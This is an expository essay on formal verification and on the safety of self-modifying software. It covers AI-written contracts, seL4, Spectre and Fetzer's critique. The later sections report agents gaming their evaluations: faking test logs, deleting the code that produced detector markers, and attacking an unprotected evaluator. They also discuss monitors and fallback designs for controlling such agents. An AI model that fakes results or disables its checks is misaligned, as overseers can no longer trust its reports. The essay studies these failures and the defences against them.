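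However, each proof may add assumptions about things outside the system. If each of the 100 proofs depends on one such assumption, and each assumption has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that they all hold is again about 37%. An assumption that all the proofs share, such as the soundness of one kernel or one description of the processor, adds its risk only once. This is a good reason to build all the proofs about a system on the same definitions.

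AI-written proofs can hide their assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes an AI agent that verified a family of related Rust programs in Verus. Some specifications were too weak, but "assume" statements and lemmas about unverified functions concealed this, and Verus still reported success. A reviewer can search a single function for "assume", but in a large system an assumption in one file may support a theorem in another, so the reviewer needs a list of everything the final theorem depends on.

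### Can AI models write the contracts?

Distributed synthesis is undecidable, which means no algorithm can divide every task among cooperating components. In practice, then, somebody has to propose the contracts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether AI models can write them. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contained 300 verified Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions where each function passes its result to the next. They deleted the contracts and asked the models to write new ones that would make Dafny accept the program.

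The best of 13 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs within eight attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3.3%, and three models never succeeded. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had passed at least 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.69% for DafnyCOMP, but the results they list for individual models average about 1.3%. The later conference version (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 programs with more complicated patterns of calls. In that version, the best model solved 2% of the chains.

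The 2025 version also sorts 900 failures by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that don't fit together | 39.2% | a guarantee too weak for the next function |
| Claims that contradict the code or each other | 21.7% | the assertion that 0 ≥ 1 |
| Broken arguments by induction | 14.1% | a loop invariant that the loop does not preserve |
| Other causes, including syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% | |

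In one example of the most common type of failure, the function digitSum adds up the digits of a number, so 407 gives 11. The result is never negative, but the model left this out of the function's contract. The next function required an input of at least 0. Dafny relied on digitSum's contract to check this, so it rejected a program that would have run correctly.

Xu and colleagues blame the models' architecture, but the way they built the benchmark suggests another explanation. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate Python programs into verified Dafny, a fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on Dafny's errors. This worked for 564 of 1,200 programs (47%), and the benchmark's 300 programs come from those. So the model that solved 3.3% of the tasks had already produced working contracts for all of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because during the translation Claude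 could also choose the code and how strong to make each contract. Still, much of the difficulty probably came from having to write all the contracts at once without seeing Dafny's errors. However, the conference version reports that the problem persisted when the models could use more computation.

Models do far better when experts have already written the contracts. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 849 functions from eight real systems written in Rust, including operating systems, storage software and a memory allocator. The model had to prove one function at a time, and Verus assumed all the others met their contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94%, at an average cost of about $14 per function. For one operating system, AI models also completed 33 proofs that its human developers had not finished.

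For 460 of the functions, the experts had stated helper lemmas, which break a long proof into smaller ones. Without them, Opus 4.5's success rate on those functions fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, software that manages groups of servers, it proved only 41% without them, at $96 each. That project's specifications average about 2,000 lines per function. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 500 Lean tasks that success depended strongly on how much of the surrounding project a proof relied on. These results are consistent with DafnyCOMP's. Proving a function against a given contract is now often routine for the best models, but that does not show they can choose contracts that fit together.

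*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to give models better feedback on contracts. AI agents write a contract for each function, and a checker explores all runs up to a fixed length. Suppose the checker finds that a function fails on the input −5, but the function's only caller passes it results from digitSum. The agent can add the precondition that the input is at least 0, and the checker must then confirm that digitSum guarantees this. A correction to one function's contract thus spreads to its callers. The method has found faults in real device drivers, but when it finds no fault, that result covers only runs up to the chosen length.

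### One theorem from the application to the processor

A contract between two components is also a specification, so it can be wrong. Erbsen, in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, proposes a way to avoid having to trust it:

1. State the contract between two neighbouring parts once, in a proof assistant.
2. Prove that one part meets the contract and that the other works correctly with any part that meets it.
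3. Combine the proofs into a theorem about the whole system that does not mention the contract.

For the pump, the final theorem would be only that a request for v millilitres leads to the delivery of v millilitres, with no mention of t or d. A mistake in the contract between the planner and the driver could then make the proof fail but could not make the theorem false.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, did this for a device that switches a light on or off when it receives a message over a network. They described the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor in Rocq as one mathematical object, and proved that it behaves correctly. The meaning of each machine instruction is an internal contract between the compiler and the processor, so an error in the description of the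 instructions can't invalidate the final theorem. OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code, by contrast, depend on such a description being correct.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) later verified a stack with more varied software but without a proved processor. Their server, described in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, changes a single bit when it receives a properly authenticated message. They proved some parts as mathematical functions, others as C-like programs and others directly as machine code. The result is still one theorem, checked by Rocq's kernel, with no need to trust a compiler or any other verification tool. Teams can therefore use different methods in a whole-system proof, as long as all the results can be stated in the same logic.

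These techniques do very little to reduce the work, which Erbsen's thesis describes as taking several people several years. Larger proofs usually leave some connections between components unproved. AlphaProof Code, for example, assumes that the basic cryptographic operations meet their contracts. Apple combined proofs with other checks for its new encryption code, which is part of a library on more than 2.5 billion devices. According to CyberScoop's *Apple open-sources quantum-resistant encryption code*, Apple proved the core mathematics and found a missing step that could have silently broken digital signatures. It used conventional tests for the parts its tools could not handle, and its engineers evaluated how the pieces worked together.

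### Proved walls around unproved software

A system can also be safe without a proof of every part, if the proved parts prevent the others from doing damage. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before the programme, skilled attackers could have taken it over fairly easily. The engineers moved its mission software onto the seL4 operating-system kernel and divided that software into partitions. Some partitions held new, verified software, while others held ordinary software that nobody had proved correct.

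In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the aircraft, along with control of a partition that handled non-critical functions such as the camera. They could not get out of that partition or disrupt the flight.

The flight software's contract assumes that nothing else changes its memory. Without partitions, every other program on the computer would have to guarantee this, including the camera software. With seL4, the guarantee comes from the kernel's proof and holds even if an attacker has completely rewritten the camera software. But a partition doesn't protect the flight software from false data that it accepts as input. If it steered by the camera's pictures, an attacker could send it false ones. The exercise was also a test by one team over a limited time, so it supports the proof's assumptions about the real aircraft but doesn't prove them.

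### Timing, hardware faults and users

Some attacks succeed against correctly proved software by using hardware behavior that the proof's model leaves out. Two programs on one processor normally share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used. If those parts depend on a secret key, the timings reveal something about the key, even though the spy program never reads the other program's memory.

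Speculative execution makes such leaks much worse. A fast processor predicts the result of a test and continues before the actual result is available. Suppose a program reads byte i of a packet only after testing that i < n, as the packet filter in the proof-carrying code example does. If an attacker supplies an i that is too large, the processor may predict that the test will succeed, read a secret byte beyond the packet, and use it to choose the next address to read. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves the data from that address in the cache. The attacker then times memory reads to find out which address it was, and so learns the secret byte.

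Researchers disclosed attacks of this kind, called Spectre, in January 2018. A related attack, Meltdown, let ordinary programs read the memory of the operating-system kernel on many Intel processors. Neither contradicted seL4's theorems, which assume that the hardware behaves as described and do not cover leaks through timing. But on much of the available hardware, one program could still learn another's secrets despite those theorems. When many proofs share a false assumption, the guarantees of all of them may no longer hold.

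The seL4 developers added an option that protects against Meltdown. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues described changes to seL4 that divide some parts of the cache between partitions and clear others when the processor switches programs. This works only if the processor lets software clear everything the programs share, which the processors they tested did not fully allow. A stronger approach is to include the circuit in the proof. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) does this for small security devices, with a proof that extends from the application's specification down to the circuit and also covers timing leaks.

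A physical chip may not follow even a perfect description of its circuit. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so a program could change memory that the operating system had forbidden it to access. In 2021 Google engineers reported that, among several thousand machines, they typically found a few processor cores that sometimes calculated wrong results without warning. Designers protect against such faults with error-correcting memory or by comparing the results of several processors. These measures reduce the probability of failure, so reasoning about reliability at the hardware level is again statistical.

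Users' mistakes can also cause harm when a system works as its makers proved. If a nurse enters 50 ml instead of 5, the repaired pump will deliver 50. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed a coming military attack in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. Signal's encryption protected the messages only from people outside the group, so the journalist could read them. A specification can require the program to ask for confirmation or to reject an unusual dose, but no theorem about the program can guarantee that the user's answer is right.

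### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that these gaps make program verification impossible in principle. His target was the view, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare had expressed, that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute a year later. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes a summary of the argument that Fetzer himself accepted, with a reservation about the first step. It runs roughly as follows:

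1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can do this for an algorithm, which is abstract. A program that runs on a machine is part of a physical process, and people can know physical processes only through observation, which is never certain.
3. The effort to guarantee reliability therefore gains little and may do harm, because no such guarantee exists.

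Fetzer qualified the first step by saying that its purpose was the one he attributed to supporters of verification, but many of them denied having it. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter of protest to the journal, said he was wrong to claim that verification was supposed to provide an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose summary Barwise quotes, replied that verification aims at highly accurate predictions. They pointed out that a description of a computer's logic gates is very close to the physical machine, and that an objection to any such description would rule out physics as well. Dobson and Randell thought that some researchers had oversold verification, but that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the evidence for believing that it will.

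Barwise agreed with Fetzer that a theorem is about a mathematical model, and he warned against confusing the model with the thing itself. But he saw no special problem in applying theorems to computers. Engineers apply theorems to bridges because they have good evidence that their models of bridges are accurate, and people usually have even better evidence about computers, because they designed them.

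This answer seems right. Fetzer's second step is correct, and Spectre is an example of it, but his conclusion does not follow, because a method can be very useful without giving certainty. A proof removes errors in reasoning about the program, which are common, and leaves open whether the machine matches the model. People can investigate that question separately, and the answer applies to every program that runs on the machine. In the 2021 light controller, the remaining gap is between the circuit's description and the physical device, which is much smaller than the gap between a C program and a running computer.

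The blogger egdaylight writes that the vast majority of researchers in program verification have not taken Fetzer's objections seriously, and complains that they say "program" when they mean one of its representations. The complaint about wording is sometimes fair. Kohli and Chaudhuri, for example, recently claimed that their proof covers the exact code on people's phones. But the criticism is unfair to the seL4 and CompCert projects, which list their assumptions in detail.

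Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. Gerwin Klein told him that the seL4 team still tests code that the proof assumes to be correct, unverified configurations, and speed and other timing properties. They also check that the kernel works with other software and that its verified functions do what their designers intended. Tests alone would not be enough, though. A driver can judge from a short trip how a car will handle a steep hill, but a computer that works well in tests can still fail under conditions nobody tried. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

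## Observation of software that changes itself

Software that changes itself may produce its next version within minutes, or replace one of its parts while people are using it. Most such systems have no proofs, so their designers rely on tests and measured scores. This approach has led to real gains, but some systems have learned to raise the score without doing the task.

### Swapping parts in a running server

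Porter and colleagues build programs from small blocks with fixed interfaces. A cache, for example, offers two functions, put and get. Several blocks can provide the same interface in different ways, for instance by discarding the oldest item when the cache is full, or the least used one. A program called a meta-composer redesigns the system as it runs:

1. It starts from the main block, finds every block that provides an interface the main block needs, and does the same for the blocks it has found. This gives it a list of all complete designs.
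2. It measures the current design, for example by timing one function, and records features of the current workload.
3. A learning algorithm chooses a design to try next.
4. The meta-composer compares that design with the running one and swaps the blocks that differ.

A web server built this way had 42 possible designs, with different combinations of caching and compression. The learner predicted the speed of untried designs from the blocks they shared with designs it had tried. This let it find a good design quickly, even under realistic workloads with noisy measurements. It also chose different designs on data-centre servers and on small Raspberry Pi computers. Some of the group's systems make tens of swaps in less than a second.

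Ordinary tests miss errors that arise when software swaps one design for another, because testers start, test and shut down each design separately. Suppose one cache numbers its slots from 0 and another from 1. If the swap happens after a program has looked up a slot number but before it reads the slot, the program reads the wrong item, even though both caches passed all their tests. Porter and colleagues designed a programming language, Dana, whose rules are meant to make such mixed states impossible or at least very hard to produce, though this is weaker than a theorem covering every swap.

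A proof would have to show that no call is half finished when the swap happens, and that the function T that converts the old block's data s for the new block preserves what the data mean:

contents(T(s)) = contents(s)

A proof would also have to show that every block meets its interface's contract. This could take much less work than the number of designs suggests. Five interfaces with four blocks each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 designs, but only 20 blocks need proofs. If the contracts fit together, those 20 proofs establish that all 1,024 designs are correct.

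### How the system judges a new part

The Lancaster group also generates new blocks automatically. The running system records a short trace of calls to a block, with their inputs and results. Another program then makes random changes to the block's source code and replays the trace offline to find variants that perform better. The best variant joins the pool, and the live system learns when to use it.

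So far the group has applied this to parts that are hard to break. A hash table, for example, computes a number from each key to decide where to store it. If the function that computes this number always returns 0, every key goes in the same place, which makes the table slow but not wrong. Porter and colleagues point out that sorting is much easier to break. Choosing parts that are hard to break probably does more for correctness than replaying the trace, since a trace contains only the inputs that occurred.

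For other parts, measuring only speed is dangerous. A sorting block that always returned an empty list would be the fastest in the pool. *Losing Control* (Porter and Rodrigues Filho, 2016) suggests that a block should report an error as poor performance. For instance, if a graphics processor fails, the block that uses it for sorting reports an extremely slow time, and the learner switches to a block that uses the main processor. But this works only for errors that the block detects. The learner may even select a block that returns wrong answers without reporting an error. The paper accepts that a system learning in live use will occasionally make mistakes, which is reasonable for a web server but not for a medical pump.

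### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was to change its code only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used benchmark scores instead of proofs. Their system starts with one coding agent, which has a command line and a simple tool for editing files. The underlying AI model never changes. Each of 80 rounds works roughly as follows:

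1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. Promising agents get more, up to 200 on one benchmark.
4. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

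The last rule helped. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the latest working version did worse.

The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of reported problems in real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could now, for example, replace a single passage instead of rewriting a whole file, and make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also raised the score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% with the original agent's code to 59.5% with the best agent's.

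On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a drop is expected when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, because that score is often partly due to luck. With 60 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a small difference between two agents is weak evidence of which is better.

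### Agents that fooled their own tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced false successes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that a model sometimes wrote a fake log showing that it had run the tests and they had passed. The log became part of the text the model worked from, so the model later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem. They had the agent's code write markers whenever it used a tool. If the model's text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool instead of using one, and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage, by removing the code that wrote the markers, although the instructions forbade this. The model still invented tool results, but the detector could no longer recognise them.

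Zhang and colleagues hid the detector from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and found that cheating was more common when the detector was not hidden. But hiding it was not enough, because it relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. The trusted base of a test includes the evidence it reads as well as the test itself. People caught the cheating because the archive recorded every change.

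If an evaluator is unprotected, its scores can become meaningless. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers deliberately removed the isolation around the evaluator and stopped restoring protected files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation program, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

An agent can also raise its score without touching the evaluator. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimised code while seeing only some of the evaluation tasks. In 73.8% of optimisations of programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of those for a set of algorithm problems, the score on the visible tasks improved but performance on the hidden tasks did not. Some of this may be ordinary overfitting, in which a change happens to suit only the visible tasks, but the new version is no better either way.

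Repeated self-modification does not always increase cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured cheating on 38 cases outside the tasks used for selection. The first agent cheated in 55% of cases, and two later agents cheated in 39% and then 32%. An agent designed by people cheated in 39%. However, the last drop is only three cases, and an agent that cheats in 12 of 38 cases still needs an independent check.

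### Later self-modifying agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agent rewrite this procedure too. On a task of predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. But an existing agent designed by people scored 0.63, so the system did more than learn the format. The evaluation stayed fixed throughout, and the rule for choosing which earlier agents to modify stayed fixed in the main experiments.

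Other successors changed different parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), edits its own tools while working on a task.

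*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) comes closest to restoring proof. The agent can change its tools and methods, but a problem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof, so the agent can't raise its score by faking a log. But Lean checks only the mathematics the agent produces, and nothing proves that the agent's new code is safe or better than the old.

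### A thousand small risks

If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in 1,000 changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the chance per change would have to be about one in 100,000:

| Number of changes | Chance of at least one missed fault, at 0.1% per change | At 0.001% per change |
|---|---|---|
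| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

One misunderstanding can cause several faults, so real faults are not fully independent. This makes it less likely that any fault occurs, but more likely that several occur together.

Passing a reasonable number of tests rarely justifies such a low figure. If a fault affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. A service with 10 million requests a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

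Proofs mostly avoid this accumulation of risk because the same checker tests every version against the same specification. But the remaining risk can grow if the generator learns from rejections, because each new attempt is another chance to hit a gap in the specification or a fault in the checker.

### Statistical guarantees for each change

When nobody can prove that a change is an improvement, a statistical test can at least limit how often the system is wrong. The rule that accepts or rejects changes is called a gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Much as in the proof for the halting problem, a proposed program can depend on the gate's decision and perform badly exactly when the gate accepts it. This result does not hold if evaluation has a fixed bound and there are finitely many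 proposals.

A practical gate can reject some good changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an endless run. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, and the system must keep accepting improvements without limit. A constant error rate, however small, fails the first condition.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, meet this condition by making the test stricter each time. If δ is the total risk allowed, the k-th test may wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most

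αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these risks add up to δ over an endless series of tests. With δ = 5%, the first test may carry a risk of 2.5% and the second about 0.8%. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%.

This guarantee requires a lot of data. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons between the old and new versions are enough for one standard test. About 9,500 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of 5 percentage points on the first change, and about 25,000 are enough on the thousandth. More efficient tests can need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer.

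In one experiment, the system twice proposed a new version of an image classifier and tested each on 25,000 random draws from a fixed set of images. The first version scored 11.9 points higher than the original, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no gain in the test, and the gate rejected it. Two proposals are too few to measure the gate's error rate.

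Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found this kind of gate too strict. They tested two versions on 900 proposals each. One accepted none and the other accepted three. Their own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts, instead of the chance of accepting even one. About 3% of the changes TRUST accepted were bad, compared with about 46% for a simple gate that accepted every change with a higher score.

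The theorem behind TRUST guarantees much less than this. With the parameters used, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. It also relies on an assumption about how much reusing the same test data can bias the results. Avoiding bad changes did little to raise the final score. Averaged over the six settings in the experiment, TRUST gained 24.8 points and the simple gate gained 23.6. The difference was small because the simple gate also accepted many more good changes.

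All these guarantees concern an average score. A new version can score higher on average and still delete a user's files once in 10,000 runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses, and they require that the system can't change the evaluator. For a property that must never fail, a proof or run-time protection is a better choice.

### Proving again after every change

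A proof covers one version of a program, so developers of changing software need to run it again after each change. The core of Signal's post-quantum ratchet shows how this works:

1. An engineer changes the Rust code.
2. A tool called hax translates the code into F*, a language for writing programs with proofs.
3. F* checks again that the code can't stop with an error and that it still has certain other properties.
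4. If a proof fails, the automatic build reports an error. A team can require this check to pass before it releases the new version.

Cryspen helped build this process, but Signal's own engineers can maintain and extend the proofs. Proof maintenance would be far less practical if every change required an outside expert. The engineers also maintain a separate model of the protocol, which let them test design changes before the code was finished.

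Contracts limit how much developers have to prove again. If someone replaces insertion sort with a faster method but keeps the contract, only the new sorting code needs a proof. If the contract changes, developers must recheck every function that relies on it. A failed proof does not always mean the code is wrong, since the proof may be out of date. A self-modifying agent can safely try to repair the code or the proof, but if it can also weaken the contract, it can get any code to pass. Changes to the contract should therefore need separate approval.

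Some repairs are mechanical. In 2021 Talia Ringer and colleagues presented Pumpkin Pi, a tool that adapts Rocq proofs when a program represents its data in a new way. Suppose a developer replaces whole numbers built from zero and "the next number" with binary numbers. The tool uses two conversion functions, f and g, with proofs that

g(f(a)) = a and f(g(b)) = b

for every old number a and new number b. These show that the two forms contain the same information, so the tool can turn old proofs into proofs about binary numbers.

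An AI model can attempt less regular repairs by reading the old proof, the changed code and the error message. In both cases the kernel still checks the result.

### What a monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor watches a program and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. It doesn't need to know how the program works, so the program can change while the monitor stays the same. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, the kind that fail at a definite moment. Some examples are:

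| Property | Can such a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never delivers more than 50 ml in an hour | yes | it can add up the doses and stop the program before it exceeds the limit |
| Every list the program returns is a correctly sorted version of its input | yes | it can compare the two lists before the answer leaves the program |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | no | the answer could still come later |
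| Changing the secret key never changes what outsiders see | no | one run shows what happens with only one key |

The check on sorted lists would solve the problem with the Lancaster learner, because the empty-list program would fail it on the first non-empty input, however fast the program was. The check takes extra time on every call, whereas a proof would add no run time.

A monitor is reliable only if the program can't switch it off or falsify its input. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector failed because the agent controlled the markers it relied on. Even a reliable monitor can only block a wrong answer, not supply the right one, so the system also needs a fallback.

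### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could replace control software while a machine was running. It has three parts: a complex, unproven controller, a simple controller that has been proved correct, and a switch that selects between them. The complex controller normally controls the machine, and the simple one takes over before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover.

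Take a vehicle that must not hit a wall. It moves towards the wall at speed v, and the simple controller can brake with deceleration b, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, this is 10 metres. But if the switch waits until the vehicle is 10 metres away, it may be too late, because the complex controller could speed up before the next check. If checks are T seconds apart and the greatest possible acceleration is a, the switch should leave the complex controller in charge only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

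d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it may then need to stop. With a = 2 and T = 0.1, the limit is about 11.4 metres. The proof that the vehicle never hits the wall has three steps:

1. At the start, the vehicle has enough room to stop.
2. If the condition holds, the vehicle will still have enough room at the next check, whatever the complex controller does.
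3. If the condition fails, the simple controller brakes, and the vehicle stops in the room it has.

The proof would hold even if the complex controller were a neural network that changed a thousand times a day, because it assumes nothing about that controller except the vehicle's physical limits. Faults that accumulate over successive versions therefore can't cause a collision. A bad version may still make the vehicle useless by causing the switch to brake all the time. The proof also assumes that the brakes and sensors work, that each check happens on time, and that the complex controller can't interfere with the simple one or the switch.

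Simplex works best when the system has a safe state to return to, such as a stopped vehicle. A self-modifying coding agent can fall back on an earlier version of itself, but restoring its old code does not recall a payment it has sent or a secret it has published.
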